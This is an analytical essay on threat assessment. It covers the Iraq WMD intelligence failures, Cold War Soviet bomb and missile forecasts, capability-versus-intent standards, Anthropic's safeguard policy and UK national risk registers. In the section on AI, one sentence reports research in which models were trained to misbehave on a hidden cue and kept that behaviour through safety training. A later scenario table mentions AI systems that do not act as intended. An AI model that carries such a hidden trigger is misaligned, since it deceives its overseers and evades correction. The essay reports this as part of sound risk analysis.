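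In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The main alternative was artillery rockets, so the CIA consulted the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons. The centre wrongly judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges.

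The tubes exactly matched Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket, including in wall thickness, but the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know that rocket's dimensions. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, had published them in August 2001, but the rocket analysts said they never received its report. The CIA received an expert verdict without learning how little the experts had checked, an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

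Better communication might not have been enough, though. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying that the tubes were for centrifuges and it did not need the information. It also knew that the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The department estimated that producing one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, a number that no country trying to get the bomb had ever operated.

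The estimate included many of the analysts' doubts, but often where readers could miss them. It stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before disclosing, on page 13, that the analysts knew less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War. With war approaching, the analysts had also leaned towards the worst case without telling their readers. A CIA paper on Iraq's possible links with al-Qaeda took a similarly aggressive approach but explained it, so readers could allow for it.

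### One source counted as several

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, began telling a foreign intelligence service about the mobile germ factories. That service passed his claims to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which had sent out almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. The estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others who had supplied one report each. One of those three was already known as a fabricator, and another withdrew his story in 2003.

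Kerr and colleagues found that American collectors too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought they had more corroboration than they did. The Commission added that analysts usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one source or from several who agreed. The President's daily briefing made the problem worse, because repeated short articles on one subject look like mounting evidence even when they all rely on the same informant.

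In July 2002 one source reported on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Few people in Saddam's secretive system could have known about all four, which was a reason to doubt him. But because of secrecy, the working analysts saw only the reports on their own subject and didn't realise how much he claimed to know.

Allied governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale when their intelligence services exchange reports without identifying the sources. Each service may cite the others as confirmation when all of them have heard from the same person. This is called *circular reporting*, and the Commission thought it helped to explain why Western services seemed to agree about Iraq. In December 2002 a CIA official summarised the case for trusting Curveball and noted that several allied services also judged him credible. At least one of those services had been receiving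 Curveball's reports, so its opinion was not separate evidence that the factories existed.

Agreement among the American agencies could also mislead. The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave those reports little weight, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. Both sides were counted among the "most agencies" that agreed, even though each had rejected the other's main evidence. It would have been wrong to treat them as two supports for the claim, because if each side was right about the other's evidence, neither had a sound basis for its conclusion.

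### Corrections that arrived late

The known fabricator had come to the Defense Department through the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group. In May 2002 the department's human intelligence service issued a notice that he was unreliable, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. By July they were using the report again. It went into the October estimate, and Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, relied on it in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A defence official who knew about the notice attended the meetings held to check the speech, but did not realise that the passage came from this source.

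The CIA took five months to recognise that papers about a uranium sale to Iraq were forged. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome the papers, which purported to record a sale from Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, State Department analysts thought that month that the papers were probably not authentic, while the CIA failed to obtain and examine them. The CIA meanwhile kept reporting that Iraq was seeking African uranium. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that the papers were forgeries. They mentioned, for example, a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA agreed on 11 March that the papers were forged, just over a week before the invasion.

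Doubts about Curveball took even longer. The Defense Department's human intelligence service saw itself as only a conduit for his reports and did not try to vet him. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service that handled him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but did not think it very important because he assumed other evidence supported the claims. The Commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder as CIA officers put it in writing and as it rose through the hierarchy, much as one would expect from Huber's review. Senior officials later disagreed about who had heard what, but nobody warned Powell. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

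In these cases the delay was in correcting the evidence, but the threat assessment lagged much further behind the change in Iraq's capability. Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and American assessments still did not reflect this eleven years later. Kerr and colleagues found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998, when UN inspectors left Iraq. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of what the analysts knew dated from before the Gulf War. Iraq caused much of this lag by keeping the destruction secret. Because no American agency knew about it, a better handoff between them could not have passed it on.

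### How much did the separation matter?

Few of these failures occurred between weapons analysts and country analysts. The table shows where the main gaps were.

| Failure | Type of error | Gap between |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker lorries | Lost nuance | Weapons analysts and readers of the estimate |
| Extra satellite pictures | Lost nuance | Collectors and weapons analysts |
| Aluminium tubes | Lost nuance | Technical specialists in different agencies |
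| Several descriptions of one source | Double-counting | Collectors and analysts |
| Circular reporting | Double-counting | Allied intelligence services |
| Fabricator's report | Lag | Collectors and analysts |

The split between weapons and country analysts matters more for the question of whether Saddam had disarmed, which neither group asked. The Commission criticised the agencies for this but doubted that political analysis would have changed their conclusion, because the country analysts shared the weapons analysts' assumption. In a 1993 estimate of Saddam's chances of staying in power, the agencies called UN sanctions, the pressure that led him to disarm, his "Achilles' heel", but they assumed that he would not fully comply with the UN resolutions.

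In twelve years the agencies did not produce a single paper on the possibility that Saddam no longer had weapons of mass destruction. The national intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish one even as a "red-team" exercise, in which analysts deliberately argue against the accepted view. The truth was also unusually hard to guess, because Saddam had told only a few close advisers and wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. His own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had none.

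Kerr and colleagues also thought that re-examining the assumptions would probably not have changed such firmly held judgements. Their praise for the country analysts doesn't contradict this, because those analysts were right about what would happen after Saddam fell, which is a different question from what he had done with his weapons.

Even so, taking seriously the possibility that Iraq had disarmed could have made a difference later. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of an explanation that starts at zero. Suppose that analysts had given disarmament a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and that an inspection was twice as likely to find nothing if Iraq had disarmed. Three independent inspections that found nothing would have raised the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30%. (The rise would be smaller if a single concealment scheme could explain all three results.) UN inspectors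 returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, but the Senate Intelligence Committee learned that many analysts did not regard this as significant.

The drones fit the argument about separation better. Weapons analysts correctly judged that the drones could deliver biological agents, but they were wrong about what Iraq wanted them for. They left other possible missions out of the estimate because, as one of them explained, it was about weapons of mass destruction and not Iraq's drones as a whole. The division of labour thus narrowed the question. But Air Force intelligence objected, judging that the drones were mainly for reconnaissance. It based this judgment largely on technical grounds, such as the drones' small size, so reaching the better answer did not require an expert on Saddam.

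Separation also helped to preserve good judgements. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Readers of the estimate could see both dissents, which a merged office might have settled internally. The Commission thought the main problem was that most analysts "were thinking the same thing", and it wanted more competition between agencies.

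Sharing information also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about several early warnings about Curveball, including one from a second foreign intelligence service that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. They kept believing him because his account was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already thought about Iraq.

Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Senate committee and the Commission found no evidence that it had altered the judgements about weapons, but Kerr and colleagues left open whether the general climate had contributed. They noted that analysts were constantly questioned about links between Saddam and al-Qaeda but kept their view that the two had no operational relationship. On weapons, analysts and policy makers already agreed, so any pressure would have been harder to detect.

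The gaps between bodies therefore explain the agencies' certainty better than their belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. If every caveat had reached every reader, the agencies would probably still have suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, which the Commission considered a reasonable hypothesis given Saddam's record. But they would have had much less reason to express high confidence. The agencies had written that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons, while the Senate Intelligence Committee thought the evidence could support a judgement that Iraq "may have" kept chemical and biological materials from before the Gulf War.

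## Should a threat be judged by what an adversary could do or by what it is likely to do?

Under the "could" standard, an assessor reports what an adversary might achieve with its skills, its materials and any foreign help, if it chose to try. The "likely" standard also takes into account whether the adversary will try and how fast it will probably go. The Iraq estimate did not disclose that it leaned towards the worst case, so readers couldn't tell whether a judgement described the most Iraq might have done or what it had probably done.

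The same engineering finding can support very different warnings. Suppose engineers judge that a state has an 80% chance of testing a long-range missile within five years of deciding to build one, and country analysts see a 25% chance that it will decide to start now. The chance that it starts now and tests one within five years is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, which is "highly unlikely" on the UK's probability yardstick. But an assessor using the "could" standard can correctly write that the state is "highly likely" to succeed if it tries, and a reader who overlooks the "if" will put the chance at 80% instead of 20%.

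### The Soviet bomb

Between 1946 and 1949, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates repeatedly forecast when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the predicted dates changed.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
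| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts and almost four years before the "most probable" date. A 1948 CIA memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had given mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date, about ten months after the actual test. In October 1949, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* contrasted the explosion with an interagency committee's estimate from that July, which had also given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

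The "could" date was closer than the "likely" date, but it was still too late, because both assumed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the country had little usable ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere. The analysts also based their timetable on the American bomb project. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. They added the time the Americans had taken from that point to build a bomb, which gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". British intelligence relied on similar reasoning about uranium when it forecast a bomb by January 1951, so its forecast did little to confirm the American one.

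Evidence against the belief had begun arriving in December 1946, when a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tonnes a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tonnes a year. Shipping papers later showed railway wagons of it leaving for a uranium works near Moscow. That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month, a rate that in less than four years would have used up all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviet Union had. The analysts concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly, rather than that the geological figures were too low.

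Historians give several reasons for the failure. Steury says the office had cut itself off from most of the defence and foreign policy establishment, and an outside committee had criticised its "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence months before the test. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, thinks the analysts were preoccupied with the "big picture" of Soviet intentions. The office produced roughly 80 estimates in those years, none of them devoted to atomic energy.

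Isolation cannot explain the failure over the calcium reports, because the analysts received and discussed them. Steury suggests that physicists and engineers, who were used to hard data, may have distrusted information from spies. The office was right about Soviet intentions even though it badly misjudged what the Soviet Union could build. It judged that an attack on the West was unlikely, and later research supports this.

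### The missile estimates

In November 1995, American intelligence agencies considered which countries might build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, a missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres) that could hit North America. Their main judgement, in the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), was that no country "other than the major declared nuclear powers" would acquire a missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states by 2010. This left out Alaska and Hawaii, parts of which might have been within range of the Taepo Dong-2, a North Korean missile then in development.

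The agencies mixed the two standards. They thought India, Israel and Japan could build an ICBM in as little as five years but were unlikely to want one, and that North Korea was unlikely to acquire the technology for a longer-range missile. GAO, the audit office of Congress, objected that the main judgement implied 100% certainty, which was unjustified given the agencies' own caveats and gaps in intelligence.

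The CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996) criticised the agencies for judging different weapons by different tests. The panel, led by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, found that the agencies had dismissed ballistic missiles as too hard for a hostile state to build, and so had paid little attention to motive. They accepted that a hostile state could fire a cruise missile from a ship off the American coast, but dismissed the threat because they saw no good reason for anyone to do it.

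This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an analyst can rule out a threat by showing that the adversary lacks either the capability or the intent. But the agencies had a good technical case for ruling out the ballistic missile threat and little evidence about the motives for using cruise missiles. Failing to think of a motive doesn't show that no adversary has one, and the panel identified several possible motives.

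Some members of Congress remained dissatisfied and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Its nine members concluded unanimously in the *Executive Summary of the Report* (July 1998) that North Korea and Iran could acquire the means to strike the United States "within about five years of a decision" to do so, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

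Intelligence analysts usually worked forward from the tests and factories they could confirm. The Commission reached this view by asking instead how much each country still had to do before a first flight, and what foreign help or shortcuts might speed it up. This meant extrapolating beyond the hard evidence, which the Commission defended openly. It found that assessments confined to what was known had lagged behind the real state of important programmes by two to eight years. For example, the agencies had expected any country to run a series of tests before deploying a missile, but North Korea deployed its medium-range No Dong after what the Commission believed was a single successful flight.

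The military was not persuaded. On 24 August 1998 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to a senator that the chiefs "remain confident" of getting the necessary warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. A week later North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket with a third stage that American intelligence had not known about. The third stage failed, and its satellite did not reach orbit.

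Many commentators thought the launch proved the Commission right. The agencies' own review, in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), was more mixed. In 1994 the agencies had forecast roughly the right date for a North Korean rocket with the potential to reach ICBM range, but they had expected flight tests to begin years earlier and the larger Taepo Dong-2 to be the first with that range.

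The 1999 estimate judged both what a country could do and what it was likely to do. Walpole (2000), the intelligence officer in charge of the estimate, said in *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security* that earlier reports had concentrated on what was most likely and the Rumsfeld report only on what a country could do, and that an honest analysis needed both.

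| Country | What it could do | What analysts thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Convert the Taepo Dong-1 into an ICBM with a light payload, or test a Taepo Dong-2 at any time | Probably a Taepo Dong-2 test in 1999, unless politics delayed it |
| Iran | Test an ICBM with a light payload in a few years, and a heavier one in 2005–2010 | Opinions ranged from a "likely" test before 2010 to less than an even chance by 2015 |
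| Iraq | The same, if it began at once and got enough foreign help | Opinions ranged from "likely" to "unlikely" before 2015 |

Analysts disagreed much more about what countries were likely to do than about what they could do. Walpole had expected this, because more variables affect what a government will choose to do. The "could" judgments look more solid only because the question is easier. Some analysts complained in the estimate itself that emphasizing what countries "could" develop lent too much credence to implausible missiles. *Rumsfeld Reprise* (Thielmann, 2003) made the same criticism. Readers learned that Iraq could test a missile "in a few years" before they learned that hardly anyone expected it to do so.

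The agencies also began dating a threat from a missile's first successful flight test instead of its deployment, reasoning that a government might use even one barely tested missile for blackmail. That change alone brought the forecasts forward by a few years. A reader comparing the 1995 and 1999 forecasts could mistake this shift for faster progress in North Korea.

### How the forecasts turned out

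North Korea first tested an ICBM on 4 July 2017, and DW's *US confirms North Korea tested ICBM* (2017) reported American confirmation the next day. 38 North's *Early Observations of North Korea’s Latest Missile Tests* (2017) estimated from the height the missile reached that its range was more than 7,500 kilometres. With a warhead of 650 kilograms or less, it might have reached the American west coast.

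| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: no new country will have a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states | November 2010 | Correct, by more than six years |
| 1998: North Korea could strike the United States within about five years of deciding to | July 2003, if it had already decided | The first ICBM test came 19 years after the report |
| 1999: the United States will most likely face a North Korean ICBM threat | 2015 | Two years too early, or correct if satellite launchers count |

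The last result depends on the definition of an ICBM. The agencies counted a satellite launcher as a potential ICBM, and North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. Even by that definition, the 1995 forecast was correct, and the Commission's five years had passed long before the launch.

The Commission's forecast is almost impossible to check, because it counted five years from a decision to build an ICBM, and nobody outside North Korea knows when that decision was made. The Commission's defenders can reply that the forecast was exactly right if North Korea decided only in 2012. But the Commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory, which suggests that the five years had already begun. Thielmann concluded in 2003 that the Commission had been wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could work,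 or both. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission’s Predictions*, a later article in the Commission's favour, conceded that the threats had taken more than 15 years to mature.

The "likely" standard did better here, but this is one country and one weapon, and in 1949 the "likely" date was the worse of the two. A correct forecast doesn't show that the agencies' certainty in 1995 was justified. They later underestimated North Korea. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides* describes how the speed of the country's progress surprised them.

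Preparing for the worst also had drawbacks. According to Thielmann, the Rumsfeld report helped to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and shifted money towards defences against ICBMs. Yet the 1999 estimate noted that delivering a weapon of mass destruction by ship, lorry or aeroplane would be cheaper and probably more reliable. Walpole told the Senate that attackers would probably use such means before missiles.

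### Is capability enough for judging AI?

Some people argue that threats from AI should be judged on capability alone, because intent is unknowable or changes too fast. An AI company may have hundreds of millions of users and know almost nothing about their plans. When the worry is that an AI system might itself cause harm, it is unclear what its "intent" would be. The same model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, and researchers have trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue and found that later safety training did not remove the behaviour. Governments' intentions also change. The 1999 missile estimate noted that Iraq had shared interests with the United States only fifteen years before.

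The Gates panel recalled that Cold War estimates of Soviet nuclear forces had for years avoided saying what the forces were for, partly because analysts disagreed so fiercely about it. Few policy makers minded, since the forces were so large. The panel thought this approach no longer worked for small missile programmes, because motive affects what a country needs to build. A missile meant to destroy a particular base must be much more accurate than one meant to terrify Tehran, which can miss its aim point by kilometres. Testers of AI models likewise need to consider intent to tell how much capability is enough for an adversary's purpose. A criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital may need a much less capable model than a state that wants to stay hidden in a power grid for years.

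The main objection to judging on capability alone is that it treats every ability as a danger. Leaving out intent means assuming that somebody will certainly try, which would overstate the padlock owner's risk tenfold. The size of the error also varies between threats, so it puts them in the wrong order, as uneven caution about chemicals does. A model that can explain how a virus spreads or find flaws in software is useful to doctors and security engineers, and nobody can tell from its test score alone how many of its users are attackers.

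How bad the assumption is depends on how many people have the ability. If N people have it, and each independently has a chance q of trying to misuse it in a year, then

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If five governments are able to carry out an attack and each has a 1% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt is about 5%, so treating an attempt as certain is badly wrong. If five million people are able to and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the chance is over 99%. Treating an attempt as certain is then nearly right, although the attempt may still fail. The argument for judging a threat by capability alone is therefore much better for a model that anyone can download than for one that needs a state laboratory to be dangerous. Even for the downloadable model, the one-in-a-million figure requires a judgement about intent.

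An official can wait for signs of intent only if they will appear early enough to respond. Suppose an adversary needs five years to build a missile and keeps its decision secret for the first three. That leaves two years, which is enough to negotiate but probably not to build a missile defence, so work on the defence has to start when the adversary is able to build the missile but has shown no sign of doing so. With AI, there can be almost no time to respond. A user who has a dangerous model can decide to misuse it and begin the same afternoon, and a company cannot recall a model from people who have copied it.

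An adversary's capability is a reasonable trigger for precautions that take a long time to prepare or cannot be added later, but it is a poor way to decide which of many possible dangers deserves the most money. For that decision, officials need separate judgements of what an adversary could do and how likely it is to try.

### A company that could not rule it out

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, used a precautionary trigger when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a model with its existing safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. Otherwise, it had to apply stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

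Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, and Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

This rule reverses the burden of proof. Suppose testers see a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that acts only on what is likely would leave its safeguards unchanged, while a company that acts unless it can put the chance below 5% would strengthen them. The phrase "sufficiently far away" doesn't specify a cut-off. But Anthropic reported its uncertainty plainly and applied its caution to the decision, as Nichols and Zeckhauser had urged regulators to do.

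Capability triggered the decision, but the safeguards depended on a threat assessment, because to set them the company had to judge who might attack and how skilled they would be. The earlier level included defences against opportunistic model theft, and ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

A rule of this kind becomes less useful as models improve. If testers can no longer rule out a dangerous ability in any new model, every new model gets the stricter safeguards and the rule no longer distinguishes between them. The company then needs another way to decide which models require even more protection.

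Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy. It released Version 3.0 in February, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix has notes on the safety levels.

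In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the roadmap and risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk report can take account of who is likely to misuse a model and how well the safeguards work. But outsiders may find such judgements harder to check than a test score, especially when the company does not share the evidence about its users.

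## How do national risk registers rate threats, and where does AI fit?

A national risk register rates dangers as different as floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts on a common scale, so that a government can decide how much to prepare for each. Officials write a scenario describing a bad outcome that could happen, then score how likely it is.

The UK keeps a secret National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition of the register, published in July, contains 87 separate risks plus 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

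### How the UK rates a risk

The new risks in the 2026 edition include a cyber attack on the police. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Supplementary Written evidence*, submitted to Parliament in April 2026, describes the scenario. Malicious software spreads through national and local police systems, and forces disconnect from them to contain it. Officers lose access to intelligence, and investigations suffer. Severe disruption lasts several days, and rebuilding the systems could take months.

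Officials produce and rate a scenario like this in six steps.

1. *A department takes ownership.* Whichever department deals with the subject from day to day must assess the risk and make sure that plans exist.
2. *The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario.* It consults experts and leaves out highly unlikely extremes.
3. *It scores the likelihood from 1 to 5.* The score covers the next two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, and the next five for everything else, because malicious threats can change faster.
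4. *It scores the impact from 1 to 5.* The score combines seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment.
5. *It rates its confidence in both scores.* The rating depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions, and outside events that could change the answer.
6. *Experts challenge the result.* They come from industry, charities, universities and government, and look for gaps and inconsistent scores. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), an independent chair leads each panel.

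The confidence ratings are a strength. In the 2023 edition, lines extending from each dot on the chart showed how uncertain its position was. Readers could therefore see the uncertainty alongside the rating, whereas readers of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq had to search for it.

The public version loses some of this detail. In 2023, the Cabinet Office sorted the most sensitive risks into groups of similar ones and plotted only each group's average scores. If a group contains two attacks with likelihoods of 2 and 4, the chart shows a 3, which is wrong for both. The public version also comes later. The police knew in April that the cyber attack was entering the secret assessment, but the public register did not include it until eleven weeks later.

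### What a likelihood score contains

Each likelihood score covers a range of probabilities, and from 2 to 4 the top of each range is five times the bottom.

| Score | Chance of the scenario in the period | Terms on the probability yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Mostly "highly unlikely" |
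| 5 | Above 25% | "Unlikely" and everything above it |

The top score starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly improbable. This makes the yardstick too coarse for scoring them. If an intelligence analyst reports a "remote chance" of an attack, the department can't tell whether to score it 1, 2 or 3, although a 3 can mean a chance more than 25 times that of a 1.

The Cabinet Office's published method gives no formula for combining intent, capability and vulnerability in a malicious risk, but multiplying the three shows how the score behaves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a criminal group will try to disable a water company's systems within two years. If it tries, there is a 30% chance that it has the necessary skill, and if it has the skill, a 25% chance that the company's defences fail. The chance of a successful attack is

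0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.015

or 1.5%, which scores 3. Now suppose that a new AI model doubles the chance that the group has the skill, from 30% to 60%. The result rises to 3%, and the score is still 3. A reader of the register would see no change, even though the danger had doubled. If the group is also twice as likely to try because the attack has become easier, the result is 6% and the score rises to 4.

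A department that uses a finding from the AI Security Institute to adjust the capability term therefore also has to find out whether criminals have noticed the new model and whether water companies are using it to repair their systems.

The different time periods also make the scores for attacks and accidents harder to compare. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years and a 9.6% chance within five, so it would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident. It is reasonable to look less far ahead for attackers, but a planner has to convert both likelihoods to the same period before comparing them.

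Readers can easily mistake the likelihood of one scenario for the likelihood of the whole threat. The 2026 guide gives a future pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, but that figure excludes pandemics milder than the reasonable worst case, in which up to half the population has symptoms. The department's choice of scenario therefore affects both the likelihood and impact scores. Suppose experts see a 20% chance of a new disease that kills at least 100 people in the UK, and a 2% chance of one that kills at least 100,000. A department could put either in the register. The first would have the higher likelihood and the second the higher impact, and a planner who saw only one would not know about the other.

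### What reviewers wanted to change

In 2021 the government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. In *Building Resilience* (2023), the academy recommended using several scenarios to explore each risk, looking further ahead, and paying more attention to how one emergency sets off another. It also wanted decisions to depend more on how bad an event would be and how well prepared the country was, and less on likelihood.

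This last recommendation is sensible when nobody can estimate likelihood well. If two disasters would be equally bad and the country is ready for only one, preparing for the other is usually a better use of money. But almost any country is unprepared for an asteroid strike, so officials still need some idea of how probable an event is to decide which scenarios deserve a place on the list.

The government accepted part of this. It now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and the 2026 register has more than one scenario for some risks, such as flooding. But most risks still have a single worst-case scenario.

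The international security scholar David Blagden made a broader criticism in *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018). He drew nine lessons from the British experience and doubted that scores for likelihood and impact could be a sound basis for national strategy.

Hostile states are the hardest case for such scores because they respond to what the government does. Suppose the chance of a state attacking an undersea cable is 1% while the navy patrols it and 8% if the patrols stop. The register would correctly record 1%. If ministers then cut the patrols because the risk looked small, the score would become wrong. A register could reduce the problem by giving two figures, one with current defences and one without, but the department would have to predict how an adversary would react to a policy the government hasn't adopted.

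### The pandemic on the register

Covid-19 in the UK is the best-documented test of the method. Before 2020, officials had put a pandemic in the highest tier of risks. In a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), the opening speaker recalled a senior official saying that other governments saw the British assessment as a "gold standard".

The difficulty was the kind of pandemic they had in mind. The 2017 public register had separate scenarios for influenza and for other new infectious diseases, and the two scenarios differed enormously in size.

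| Scenario in the 2017 register | People with symptoms | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Up to half the population | 20,000 to 750,000 |
| Other emerging infectious disease | Several thousand | Up to 100 |

By January 2023, according to the same peer, about 211,000 people in the UK had died of Covid-19. That is more than 2,000 times the upper figure in the scenario for other new diseases, but only 28% of the upper figure for influenza. Officials had therefore prepared for deaths on this scale, but from influenza rather than from another new disease.

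It mattered because influenza and coronaviruses call for different preparations. The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with absences from work. Flu antivirals do nothing against a coronavirus, and the country had no plans for testing and tracing contacts on the scale it turned out to need.

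The Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. It found that the government had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on the likelihood of that scenario. Hallett thought a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad. The report also found that planners had focused on the effects of a disease rather than on preventing its spread, and had given too little thought to vulnerable people and to how risks interact. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of a single worst case.

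The Inquiry blamed the pandemic failure on "groupthink" among the scientific advisers and too little challenge from outside. A gap between organisations was not the main cause, because the health department owned both scenarios and the influenza figures did not have to pass between ministries. The Iraq failure was similar because most analysts in most agencies shared an assumption that better communication would not have corrected.

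However, specialists' knowledge of coronaviruses did not reach planners as a scenario of what might happen to the UK. The specialists knew that such diseases could spread between people and kill a large share of those infected. MERS kills roughly a third of the people known to have caught it. Planners received an estimate of up to 100 deaths, without a warning that a coronavirus which spread more easily could kill thousands of times as many.

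The government has since acknowledged that the old worst case was based on influenza, and says in the *Resilience Action Plan* that its approach now includes all five routes by which diseases spread. The 2026 register plans for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X". The guide still assumes that up to half the population falls ill, as in the 2017 influenza scenario, but says the true share could be higher or lower. Ebola and similar outbreaks have their own entry.

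### Five futures with no probabilities

The UK government publishes its AI forecasts in a very different form from its risk register. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), released a month before the register, describes five possible futures. The science department and the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, helped to produce it.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
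|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations adopt it, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Adoption is wide, and security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | The same | AI does most tasks without people, and many lose their jobs |
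| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks |

These futures have no probabilities because of how the office chose them. To develop the first set in 2023, it picked five uncertainties, including AI's capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 edition adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty but broadly keeps this approach.

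The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so the set is not a sample of likely futures. The office leaves likelihood outside the scope of the work, and nothing in the method supports giving each scenario a 20% chance. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, so the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and their chances need not add up to 100%.

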